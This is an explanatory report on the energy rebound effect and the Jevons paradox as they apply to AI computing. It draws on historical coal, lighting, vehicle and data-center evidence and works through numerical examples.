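# Will More Efficient AI Computing Lower or Raise Total Energy Demand?

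## How an efficiency gain can lower or raise energy use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run mostly in data centers, which are buildings full of computers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and demand, estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Yet AI-focused data centers, which have large numbers of specialized AI chips, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

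The two figures are compatible because total energy use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If the tasks had stayed the same, a tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50% rise in total use would mean fifteen times as many tasks. But the tasks have changed, and the IEA notes that newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text answer.

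AI is using less energy per task but more in total, and it is hard to tell whether the efficiency gains are causing the growth. Efficiency makes AI cheaper, and people buy more of what gets cheaper, so the gains may be the reason total use is growing. Better models and new customers may instead be driving the growth, which would then have been even larger without the gains. Economists have debated these two possibilities since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons claimed that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

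### Basic terms

AI companies use computing in two stages. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model for users, and it now uses more energy than training, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Language models read and write text in tokens, small pieces that are often shorter than a word, and companies measure and price AI use by the token. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and calls the model repeatedly, so one request to an agent can use orders of magnitude more tokens than a simple question.

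Power is the rate of energy use, measured in kilowatts (kW) for a rack of machines and in gigawatts (GW), or millions of kilowatts, for the largest sites. Energy is the amount used over time. A machine that draws 1 kW for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), and a 1 GW load that runs all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kWh. A data center's grid connection limits the power it can draw, and its electricity bill depends mostly on the energy it uses.

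Efficiency can improve in the building, the chips or the software. The usual measure for buildings is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. The IEA gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total electricity use by a quarter. The measure for chips is performance per watt, or computation per unit of power, which has improved by roughly 30–40% a year in leading AI chips over the past decade. Software gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability. The IEA cites research that found this requirement halves about every eight months for language models.

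### Rebound and backfire

A simple engineering estimate of an energy saving assumes that people will go on using the machine exactly as before. Usually they use it more. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that this extra use takes back, and Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, writes it in a form equivalent to:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

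*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) illustrates the rebound effect with an air conditioner that uses 100 kWh a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kWh. If people respond to the cheaper cooling by using 1 kWh more, the actual saving is 9 kWh and the rebound is 10%. Any rebound below 100% leaves energy use lower than it would have been without the efficiency gain. At 100% the gain saves nothing, and above 100% it raises energy use, which economists call backfire. The Jevons paradox is the claim that efficiency gains do backfire.

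*The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review of more than 500 studies for the UK Energy Research Centre, divides the extra energy use that can follow an efficiency gain into direct and indirect rebound. Direct rebound comes from using more of the improved service itself, as when the owner of a fuel-efficient car drives farther. Indirect rebound covers all other extra energy use. The driver may spend the money saved on fuel on an overseas flight, and a factory with lower costs may expand and buy more materials. Indirect rebound also includes the energy used to make the efficient equipment. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of all these effects, including those of any faster economic growth. With AI, direct rebound occurs when a company runs more queries because each one costs less, and indirect rebound occurs when a company spends its savings on business travel.

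Some side effects of an efficiency gain lower energy use. *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications* (Borenstein, 2013) considers a consumer with a fixed budget. When a service becomes cheaper, the consumer is slightly richer and buys more of most things. The consumer also switches toward the cheaper service and away from other purchases, which would have used energy too. Borenstein shows that the total rebound can even be negative, meaning that the efficiency gain saves more energy than engineers expected. This is possible mainly when people switch away from something energy-intensive.

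The size of the direct rebound depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. (Economists often write it as a negative number, but it is positive throughout this report.) At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises use by roughly 5%. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity is above 1, meaning that use rises by a larger percentage than the price falls.

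### Why electricity's share of the cost matters

Suppose that an efficiency gain cuts the electricity per token by a small percentage, g, and changes no other cost. If electricity makes up a share s of the cost of a token, the whole cost falls by only s × g. Sellers in a competitive market pass this on as a lower price, and with an elasticity of η the number of tokens rises by η × s × g. The expected saving was g, and the extra tokens take back η × s × g of it. Dividing the second by the first gives:

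direct rebound ≈ η × s (the gain saves only energy)

Now suppose that the gain cuts every cost of a token by g, as happens when better software gets the same answer from less computation and so needs fewer chips as well as less electricity. The price falls by the full g, use rises by η × g, and:

direct rebound ≈ η (the gain cuts all costs equally)

Backfire requires an elasticity above 1/s in the first case and above 1 in the second. The first threshold is very high where electricity is a small part of the cost. Sorrell makes the same point with an example in which doubling a service's energy efficiency cuts its total cost by 25% if energy is half of that cost, but by only 5% if energy is a tenth.

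Gillingham and colleagues use a rule that looks different, in which an elasticity of 0.5 means a direct rebound of 50%, whatever the appliance cost to buy. The two rules agree because their elasticities measure responses to different prices. Theirs measures the response to an appliance's operating cost, which they take to be the price of fuel divided by the appliance's efficiency. This leaves out the purchase price, which the household has already paid. The price of tokens, by contrast, has to cover the chips as well as the energy.

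Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, extend the standard formula to include the price of equipment and find that rebound shrinks when efficient equipment costs more. Their example is the condensing boiler, which in Britain cost £200–300 more than a conventional one. In computing, by contrast, they note that machines have long become more efficient, better and cheaper at the same time. Sorrell concludes more generally that gains which also save capital, labour or materials tend to produce larger rebounds, and that backfire is most likely for widely useful technologies that are still early in their spread. AI in 2026 fits that description fairly well, which makes backfire plausible but does not show that it has happened.

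A recent result about cryptocurrency shows how cost shares can determine whether energy use rises or falls in a computing market. Bitcoin miners earn rewards by spending electricity on calculations that have no other use. Some computer scientists want miners to do useful calculations instead, such as the matrix multiplications AI depends on, and expect this to remove nearly all of the waste. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) proves that the change can increase electricity use. The mining reward subsidizes useful computing, so the price of that computing falls and customers buy more of it. Although this is a subsidy rather than an efficiency gain, the test is almost the same. When electricity is the only cost and the reward is small compared with the market, total electricity use rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1. In the paper's example, with an elasticity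 of 3 and a reward equal to a quarter of the market, electricity use rises by 20%.

Hull and Sattath then drop the assumption that electricity is the only cost. If electricity makes up 80% of the cost of mining but only 40% of the cost of useful computing, the elasticity of demand must exceed 2 before total electricity use can rise, and the threshold is higher if the reward is large. An elasticity of 1.5 could cause backfire when electricity was the only cost, but it cannot with these cost shares.

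### A worked example for an AI data center

The following calculation is this report's own and illustrates the formulas. It is not a forecast. Its only published input is the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data center, including its computers. The IEA puts this at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant.

A capital cost of $45,000 per kilowatt, spread over five years, comes to $9,000 a year. If the machines run at full power all year and electricity costs $0.08 per kWh, each kilowatt uses 8,760 kWh a year, which costs about $700, or about 7% of the $9,700 total. Electricity's share would be 8% at a capital cost of $40,000 and 6.5% at $50,000. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the share to between 13 and 14%, while including staff, repairs and interest would lower it. This example also assumes that the price of a token follows its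 cost and that the elasticity is 1.5 at every price. The 1.5 is illustrative, and published estimates for cloud computing lie on both sides of 1.

The first case is a gain that halves the electricity used per token and changes nothing else. The cost of a token falls by 3.6%, and customers use 5.7% more tokens. Total electricity use falls to 53% of its original level, rather than the 50% expected if token use had stayed the same, so the rebound cancels about 6% of the expected saving.

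If the same machines produce twice as many tokens while drawing the same power, electricity per token halves as before, but so does the cost of the machines per token. The price therefore halves, and customers use 2.83 times as many tokens. Total electricity use rises by 41%, a rebound of about 183%.

The third case is a site that already uses all the power its grid connection can deliver and has customers waiting. If the electricity needed per token halves, the operator serves twice as many tokens with the same power. Energy use does not change, so the rebound is 100%.

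| Case | Price per token | Tokens used | Total electricity | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per token halves, other costs stay the same | −3.6% | +5.7% | −47% | about 6% |
| Same machines and power give twice the tokens | −50% | +183% | +41% | about 183% |
| Fixed power, unmet demand | depends on the shortage | +100% | no change | 100% |

The last column matches the column for tokens used because each extra token needs half the old amount of electricity and the expected saving is also half the old total. The formulas for small gains would give 11% in the first case and 150% in the second, but they are only approximate for a change this large.

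The result in the second case depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, halving all costs raises use by 41% and total electricity falls by 29%. At exactly 1, total electricity stays level. The elasticity matters little in the first case, where it would have to be about 19 before the gain raised total electricity use. Whether an efficiency gain in AI can raise energy use therefore depends heavily on which other costs it cuts. Better cooling mostly saves electricity, so it is close to the first case. Software that needs less computation is close to the second, and the IEA notes that such improvements often require no new capital investment. A new chip falls somewhere between the two, depending on its price.

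In the third case, the elasticity doesn't matter as long as customers are still waiting. Because the site's power is limited, the gain neither saves energy nor causes backfire there. Energy use elsewhere could rise or fall. The site now earns more from each kilowatt, which strengthens the case for building another one, but it also serves customers whom another data center might have served. Sorrell expects rebound to be larger when measured over a longer period and a wider area, so a figure for one building is weak evidence about the industry.

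### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Rising energy use alongside rising efficiency is not enough to prove backfire. The formula measures both expected and actual savings against the energy that people would have used without the gain, which nobody can observe. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026) defines rebound this way, comparing use after an investment in efficiency with use in a scenario without the investment. If efficiency rises from 0.5 to 0.7, for instance, backfire occurs only if use of the service is more than 40% higher than it would have been without the investment, regardless of how much it has grown since last year.

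The same observed figures can fit a rebound below or above 100%, depending on how much AI would have been used without the efficiency gain. Suppose, with numbers like those at the start, that AI's electricity use rises from 100 units one year to 150 the next, while the energy per task falls to a tenth. If the number of tasks would have tripled without the gain, because the models had improved and more people had heard of them, electricity use would have been 300 units. The gain should have saved 270 of these but saved only 150, a rebound of 44%. If the number of tasks would have grown by only 20% without the gain, because AI would have stayed too expensive for most purposes, electricity use would have been 120 units. The gain should then have saved 108 units but instead added 30, a rebound of 128%.

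Writing on AI and energy often does not separate rebound, the extra use that an efficiency gain causes, from backfire, in which that extra use exceeds the saving. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that the impacts of training have grown while hardware and algorithms improved, and takes this as a sign of rebound. Backfire would produce this pattern, but so would a modest rebound combined with strong growth from other causes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) states that cheaper computation has consistently led to new applications and larger models, and it lists elastic demand among the conditions for direct rebound. Economists count any response to price as rebound, so demand does not have to be elastic for rebound to occur. Elastic demand is instead the condition for backfire when a gain cuts all costs. The IEA uses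 "Jevons paradox" to mean that lower costs spread the use of AI, whether or not the extra use exceeds the saving.

Borenstein objects to the same habit in older work, some of which credits efficiency with most of the long-run growth in society's energy use because the two rose together. Sorrell points out that changes in energy use may also lead to changes in efficiency. For example, a company whose electricity bill is growing quickly has good reason to improve its efficiency.

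Measured rebound also depends on the unit used. Most studies of driving count rebound in extra kilometers, and Sorrell notes that they miss the part of the gain that goes into heavier cars. Counting tonne-kilometers would include it. The unit matters for AI too. If a model becomes cheaper per token and its developer then lets it write ten times as many tokens before answering, use rises sharply when measured in tokens, but when measured in questions answered, it stays the same and efficiency improves less.

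Researchers can partly work around the missing comparison by simulating an economy with and without the gain, or by measuring how people respond to changes in energy prices and assuming they would respond the same way to changes in efficiency. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell warn that the second method can overestimate rebound, especially with data from years of rising prices, when people invest in efficient equipment that they keep after prices fall. Evidence is also mixed on whether people respond the same way to both. Gillingham and colleagues cite one study of passenger transport in which people reacted less to efficiency than to fuel prices, one that found no difference, and one that found the opposite.

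## British coal, modern cars and whole economies

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons warned that Britain would run short of cheap coal. He thought better engines and furnaces would use up the supply faster, although many people expected them to make it last longer. He reasoned that an industry's total coal use is the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls and customers buy more of it, until the extra furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gain saves. Where an industry's own coal use did not rise in this way, he expected its growth to raise coal use in other industries.

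Jevons limited the claim to industry. Households burned about a third of Britain's coal, and he thought any coal they saved would mostly stay in the ground for later generations.

### Jevons's evidence

Jevons measured steam engines by how much water they could lift with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. In 1769 the average engine raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot. James Watt's engine of 1776 raised 21.6 million pounds, and the average engine in Cornwall raised 43 million in 1830 and 54 million in 1859. Jevons concluded that efficiency had risen at least tenfold in under a century. The average engine's gain was slightly under tenfold, or about sevenfold if the 1859 figures were for 112 pounds of coal instead of 84, which Jevons was unsure about.

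The early history of the steam engine supports Jevons better than the table does. Thomas Savery's engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Later improvements made it worthwhile to drain mines and drive factories by steam. When an efficiency gain makes a new use possible, that use has no earlier energy consumption to reduce.

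His figures for Scottish iron are more precise. In 1828 James Neilson patented the hot blast, which feeds a furnace with heated air instead of cold. Coal use per ton of pig iron fell from seven tons to between two and two and a half.

| Scotland | 1830 | 1863 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig iron produced (tons) | 37,500 | 1,160,000 | 31-fold rise |
| Coal per ton of iron (tons) | 7 | 2 | 71% fall |
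| Coal used to make it (tons) | 262,500 | 2,320,000 | 8.8-fold rise |

Jevons wrote that coal use increased tenfold. His figures give an 8.8-fold increase at two tons of coal per ton of iron, or a 9.9-fold increase at two and a quarter tons, the middle of his range.

### How much of the rise came from efficiency

The table compares 1863 with 1830, but a test for backfire has to compare coal use in 1863 with what Scotland would have used that year without the hot blast. The invention cut the coal needed per ton of iron to two sevenths of its earlier level, so it raised coal use only if it made iron output more than 3.5 times what it would otherwise have been. That would require output without the hot blast to have been below about 331,000 tons.

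Jevons did not attempt this comparison, but his figures allow a rough one. Scottish output grew by about 6.5% a year in the 1820s. At that rate, it would have reached just under 300,000 tons in 1863 without the hot blast, which implies a rebound of about 115%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Assuming 8% a year gives a rebound of only 58%, and assuming 5% gives 207%.

Scotland's iron output might have grown faster even with the old furnaces, because Scotland had good ore and railways were creating a large new market for iron. But the old furnaces burned seven tons of coal per ton of iron, and they might have lost their customers to more efficient works elsewhere. Some of Scotland's growth came at the expense of other districts, so the Scottish figures probably overstate the effect of more efficient furnaces on British coal use. Jevons quotes a lecture on how Scottish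 competition had threatened ironworks in South Staffordshire and the north of England.

Britain's coal output was growing by about 3.5% a year, or 41% a decade, while the population grew by more than 10% a decade. Population growth therefore explains at least a quarter of the increase. The rest came from rising output per person, and the effects of exports, higher incomes, new uses and cheaper power are hard to separate. Jevons argued that efficient engines had made the country richer and more populous. Holding income constant therefore removes part of the effect he described, but without that control, growth that had other causes may be attributed to engines.

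Backfire is therefore plausible in Scottish iron and close to certain for the first steam engines. For British coal as a whole, Jevons had a good mechanism and saw efficiency and coal use rise together, but he could not measure how much of the rise in coal use was caused by efficiency. British coal output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tons, about half of what he had projected.

### Three centuries of artificial light

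Lighting has a much fuller record. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) combined British fuel prices and fuel use with the efficiency of candles, lamps and bulbs to estimate the price of light itself. They measure light in lumen-hours. A 100-watt incandescent bulb gives roughly a million lumen-hours in several hundred hours of use, or about half a year of evenings.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (£, 2000 prices) | Income per person (£, 2000 prices) | Light used per person (thousand lumen-hours) |
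|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1,750 | 1.1 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 13 |
| 1900 | 250 | 3,200 | 255 |
| 1950 | 18 | 5,400 | 3,100 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 17,000 | 13,000 |

Most of the fall in the price of lighting came from efficiency. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, fuel and electricity became 10 times cheaper between 1300 and 2000, while lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient.

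A simple calculation shows that people's response to cheaper light changed. If light use per person had risen in proportion to both income and the fall in price, it would have grown a little under 60-fold in the nineteenth century, but it actually grew about 230-fold. In the twentieth century it would have grown about 500-fold, but it actually grew about 50-fold.

To separate the effect of price from that of income, Fouquet and Pearson fitted a statistical model to every 50-year window from the early eighteenth century to 2008. They estimate a price elasticity of about 1.2 until the 1840s, rising to 1.7 in the 1860s. It fell below 1 around 1900 and has stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 since about 1910. On these estimates, more efficient lighting raised energy use for about 150 years and has reduced it since, though greater use of light has offset roughly half or more of the potential savings.

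The timing makes sense because most people spent their evenings in near darkness before gas lighting. Gas reached the middle classes in the first half of the nineteenth century, and kerosene lamps, which needed no pipes, reached poorer households from the 1860s. Good light also made it easier to work, study and go out at night, which further increased demand for it. Income mattered at least as much as price in those decades. In the 1890s, a 10% rise in income was associated with about 35% more light.

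The estimates are less reliable than the length of the series suggests. Fouquet and Pearson had too little data on lamp prices to include them, and for time windows around the 1850s and 1860s their model gave large negative income elasticities, which they could not explain and left out. They accept that some of their elasticities may be artifacts of the method. Still, the crude comparison of the two centuries gives a result in the same direction. In *Long run demand for energy services*, Fouquet (2014) finds that in Britain the response to price generally strengthened and later weakened for heating and passenger transport too.

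The same record can support opposite conclusions, depending on the period. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* concludes from Fouquet's data that efficiency saved energy in the long run and that rebound only reduced the saving. That matches the elasticities for lighting in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. Assuming a constant elasticity can lead to the opposite error. Fouquet and Pearson describe a 2010 projection, based on past trends, in which cheap LED lighting could double the energy used for light by 2030. They doubt that an elasticity of 1 holds at every stage of a country's development.

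In theory, rebound can also change as people grow richer. In the model in *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption*, expected rebound depends on the date and the consumer's wealth, so the same investment can have a different rebound at different times.

### The debate after the oil shocks

Economists revived Jevons's argument after the oil price shocks of 1973 and 1979, when governments turned to efficiency to reduce energy use. In 1980 the economist Daniel Khazzoom objected that California had ignored rebound in its new efficiency standards for appliances. Leonard Brookes, chief economist of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued more broadly that greater efficiency would raise energy use across the whole economy.

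Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, named this claim after the two men and tested it against standard growth theory, in which firms combine capital, labor and energy to produce output. He found that the theory allows for backfire, and that the size of the rebound depends mainly on how easily energy can replace other inputs. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, a history of the dispute in Issues in Science and Technology, credits him with the first formal statement of the idea.

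A simplified version of such a model shows why. Firms produce output from two inputs, energy services and a fixed stock of capital and labor. An efficiency gain lets each unit of energy provide more services. The price of energy does not change, and firms buy energy up to the point where another unit would no longer pay for itself. For a small efficiency gain:

rebound = σ ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is energy's share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms shift their mix of inputs toward energy services when those services become 1% cheaper relative to the other inputs. If energy is 5% of costs and σ is 0.5, the rebound is 53%. If σ is 1, the rebound is 105%, which is just enough for backfire. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas production function, which fixes σ at 1, so using it in this model assumes backfire before any data are examined.

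Saunders stressed that the form of the production function matters, and he did not present the result as proof of the postulate. He also showed that gains in the productivity of labor and capital raise energy use. This weakens the evidence from long-run trends, because these gains can drive up energy use while energy efficiency is also improving. Sorrell (2014) adds that production theory of this kind defines energy productivity only in economic terms and allows it to improve only through technical change or by substituting other inputs for energy. Other definitions can give different rebounds.

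Amory Lovins, a physicist who promoted efficiency as an alternative to building power plants, replied to Khazzoom in 1988 that the effect was negligible for most household appliances. Michael Grubb argued against Brookes in 1990 that the efficiency gains that come with economic growth are a poor guide to gains that a government brings about by correcting market failures. Richard Howarth made the most precise objection in 1997. He argued that people want services such as light or heat rather than energy itself, and that energy is only part of what these services cost. In his model, backfire occurs only if energy makes up most of the cost of energy services and these services make up a large part of the economy. Saunders replied in 2000, in *Does Predicted Rebound Depend on Distinguishing Between Energy and Energy Services?*, that his results still hold when the model includes a separate energy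 services sector.

None of this could settle the matter, because both sides could build a consistent model. They disagreed about the values of a few quantities, which had to be measured.

### Cars and household appliances

Economists have studied driving more than any other energy service. People who expect to drive a lot have more reason to buy an efficient car, so simply comparing drivers of efficient and inefficient cars would overstate how much efficiency increases driving. To account for this, Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, estimated driving, car ownership and fuel efficiency together, using data on US states from 1966 to 2001. They found an average rebound of 4.5% within a year and 22% in the long run. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, it falls to 2.2% and 10.7%. As people get richer, the cost of fuel matters less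 to them relative to the time that driving takes.

Estimates of the rebound in other studies of driving vary, but they rarely show backfire. Manuel Frondel and colleagues (2008) followed German households and estimated a rebound of 57 to 67%, among the highest for a rich country. Alexandros Dimitropoulos and colleagues (2018) combined 74 studies of road transport and found an average rebound of 10 to 12% in the short run and 26 to 29% in the long run.

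The effect of efficiency is easier to isolate with appliances. Lucas Davis (2008) analyzed a field trial in which households received free, efficient washing machines and then washed 5.6% more clothes. The new machines probably caused the increase, because the households had not chosen when to replace their old ones. Fouquet and Pearson cite a review estimate of 5 to 20% for the rebound in household lighting.

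Results differ for poorer households. Fouquet and Pearson also cite an estimate of 50 to 200% rebound for lighting in poor rural homes in India in the 1990s. In Mexico, Davis and colleagues (2014) used electricity bills to study a national program that helped households replace old appliances. New refrigerators cut household electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what planners had predicted, while new air conditioners increased it. Rebound only partly explains these results, because some new appliances were also larger or had more features. A refrigerator runs all day whatever its efficiency, but families in hot regions may have wanted far more cooling than they could afford.

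Sorrell's 2007 review estimates that the direct rebound for heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries is below 30%, and perhaps closer to 10% for cars. A review by Gillingham and colleagues includes the effects of spending the saved money on other things and estimates a total rebound of 20 to 40%. The evidence against backfire is strong for everyday household energy use in rich countries.

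### Estimates for whole economies

Estimates for whole economies are usually higher. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues concludes that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Many of the estimates come from simulations in which every industry and household responds to prices. Santetti surveys several of these. In a model of the United Kingdom, a 5% efficiency gain across all industries leads to a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% over about 25 years. In a model of Spain, the long-run rebound is 87%.

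Much of the gap between these results and the household studies comes from which effects they count. In a simulation of Austrian households that Santetti describes, the economy-wide rebound is 65%, of which only 8 to 12 percentage points are direct. A survey of drivers there would measure only the direct part. The gap also widens over time, because companies need years to replace machines and build new factories.

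Simulation results depend heavily on the elasticities that the modeler puts in, including the elasticity of substitution that decided the theoretical debate. They show only what would happen if those values were right.

Other studies try to estimate the rebound directly from national statistics. Stephan Bruns and colleagues (2021) used US data on energy use, energy prices and economic output from 1973 to 2016 and found a rebound of about 100% after four years. In a follow-up, Anne Berner and colleagues (2022) added four European countries and many more economic variables and found rebounds of 78 to 101%. Santetti extends the approach with a model whose coefficients can change over time, using monthly and quarterly US data from the end of 1976 to 2024.

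Santetti's main monthly model estimates the rebound at the peaks of six business cycles. The median rebound is 76 to 87% after one year and 97 to 100% after three. Santetti reads the 1990s as a period of backfire, but the highest monthly median is only 100.2%, with a range of 96.5 to 104.2%. The three-year results are better described as a rebound close to 100% at all six peaks.

These studies have a serious problem in how they identify efficiency gains. They treat any fall in energy use that the other variables do not explain as a gain in efficiency, without observing new engines or better insulation, and they count the later recovery as rebound. If a mild winter reduced energy use for a few months and use returned to normal the next year, the model could show a rebound of nearly 100% although nobody had become more efficient.

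Santetti's data make the problem worse. He removes the long-run trend from energy use and studies the remaining deviations. These tend to fade whatever caused them, so the measured rebound will drift toward 100% over time. This method would largely miss a lasting efficiency gain that slowly lowered the trend.

Estimates for the same country also differ too much to inspire confidence. Besides the results near 100%, Santetti cites one study that puts the US rebound at 13% and another that puts it at 104%. Each estimate depends on assumptions about how energy, labor and capital combine. The study that found 13% for the US used the same method for China and found a rebound above 100% between 1980 and 2010, when China was industrializing quickly.

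Household studies are the more reliable group because they measure how particular people respond to a particular change, but they leave out much of the rebound. For rich economies, a reasonable estimate is that the total rebound cancels around half the expected saving. The evidence that nearly all savings vanish within three or four years is much weaker.

### The "Generalized Jevons Paradox"

*The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy* (Oman, Espagne and Fressoz, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, compares how efficiently the world uses resources with how much it uses in total. It measures energy efficiency as world economic output (GDP) per tonne of greenhouse gas emissions. Between 1900 and 2023, this measure rose together with total emissions, and a straight line through the data explains 88% of the variation in emissions. The paper reports a similar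 pattern for water.

This does not show that efficiency caused the growth in emissions. By definition, emissions equal GDP divided by GDP per tonne of emissions. Suppose that GDP grows by 3% a year and GDP per tonne by 1%, and that neither affects the other. Emissions then grow by about 2% a year, and over a century efficiency and emissions are almost perfectly correlated. Any two series that rise steadily will look related in this way. Oman and colleagues set aside the problem of spurious correlation because they say they are interested in the trends themselves, but shared trends cause that problem.

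In their figures for nitrogen fertilizer, world use grew fivefold between the early 1960s and the mid-1980s, while GDP per tonne of nitrogen fell. Use then grew much more slowly as efficiency improved. If efficiency were the main driver of total use, use should have grown more slowly in the first period than in the second.

The paper is more useful for showing how one use of energy can increase others. Making a car in the 1930s took about seven tonnes of coal, roughly as much as the oil the car would burn over its lifetime. Cheaper driving therefore raised demand for coal as well as oil, because cars needed steel and roads. A study of only drivers' fuel use would miss this effect. Oman and colleagues say their paradox is an empirical observation rather than an economic law, and that population and economic growth were important reasons for the rise in emissions.

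### Conditions that favor backfire

The cases with good evidence of backfire, or at least a strong argument for it, have much in common, including unmet demand. Victorian families and poor households in rural India wanted much more light than they could afford, so a lower price let them buy more. An American household with a washing machine has little reason to wash twice as many clothes when each load costs less.

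New uses can push demand well beyond what existing customers want. Jevons expected a better engine to make steam plowing cheaper than plowing with horses and to replace most sailing ships with steamships, since a ship that burns less coal has more room for cargo. Fouquet and Pearson cite a proposal that radical inventions such as the steam engine lead to large rebounds, while refinements of existing machines lead to small ones. This makes cars and refrigerators a doubtful guide to a young technology such as AI. Victorian lighting may be a closer match, although its elasticities are much less certain.

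Backfire is also more likely when an efficiency gain lowers the whole cost of a service. The hot blast saved about five tons of coal on every ton of iron, enough to lower the price of iron noticeably and open new uses for it. A more efficient steam engine did not always do this. In a passage from the preface to *The Coal Question*, collected in *Quotes, data and comments*, Jevons warned that an improved engine costs more to buy and maintain, and that "the question is one of capital against current expenditure."

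These conditions can weaken as a technology spreads. Light in Britain became another 100 times cheaper during the twentieth century, a larger fall than in the nineteenth, and people kept using more of it. But by then most homes had enough light for ordinary evening activities, and use no longer grew in proportion to the fall in price.

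## Data centers from 2000 to 2023

Computing has many of the features that favor backfire. Computers became cheaper as they became more efficient, and people kept finding new uses for them. But between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing done in the world's data centers grew more than sixfold, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. This is the strongest historical evidence against assuming that more efficient computing must raise energy use.

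### The forecasts of 1999

In 1999 the consultant Mark Mills wrote *The Internet Begins with Coal* for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by a coal association. He estimated that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that all digital equipment used 13%. He and Peter Huber spread the figures in a Forbes article, "Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming." According to RMI's *Exchanges Between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, Mills and Huber expected the internet to use half of US electricity by 2008.

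Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory in California, checked Mills's estimate item by item. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) concluded that the total of 295 TWh a year was about eight times too high.

| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Corrected (TWh a year) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | Each mainframe had the power draw of a supercomputer |
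| Servers for other web sites | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted web sites as if each had its own server |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Most exchanges were far smaller than he assumed |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 1,000 watts per computer, instead of 200 at most |
| Home computers | 31 | 5 | The same, and too many hours online |

Koomey (2000) gave a fuller count the next year in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*. He estimated that all US office, telephone and network equipment used about 3% of the country's electricity, including the electricity used to manufacture it. He also pointed out that total US electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995, when internet use took off, than in the decade before.

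Mills had told Congress it was "inconceivable" that so much new equipment was not already using a significant and growing share of the nation's electricity. Koomey replied that the power each machine draws can fall faster than the number of machines rises. This had already happened with mainframes, whose power draw had fallen by more than half in ten years.

Koomey's team mainly refuted Mills's starting point, and the 1999 memo did not address future growth. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that US data centers roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. But an earlier Berkeley Lab report estimated their use at only 61 TWh in 2006, or 1.5% of US electricity.

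### Six times the work on the same electricity

Alarming forecasts returned in the 2010s. Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use?* describes a 2017 projection that data centers could account for more than a fifth of the world's energy use by 2030. Many such forecasts assumed that electricity use would grow along with a measure of demand, such as internet traffic. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) objected in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that this assumption overlooks efficiency gains over the same years.

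No agency collects official worldwide statistics on data center electricity use, so Masanet's team estimated it from equipment counts. The team used sales records to work out how many servers, storage drives and network devices were running, multiplied each count by the device's average power draw, and then multiplied the total by PUE to add cooling and other overhead.

Koomey, one of the paper's authors, lists the main results in a blog post, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Electricity use rose from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. The number of compute instances (software-defined computers running on physical machines) grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Data traffic grew 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold, but the number of physical servers rose by only 30%.

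Total electricity use stayed flat because two fast trends happened to cancel out. The number of compute instances grew by about 26% a year, while electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year. If use per instance had fallen by only 10% a year, total use would have grown by about 14% a year.

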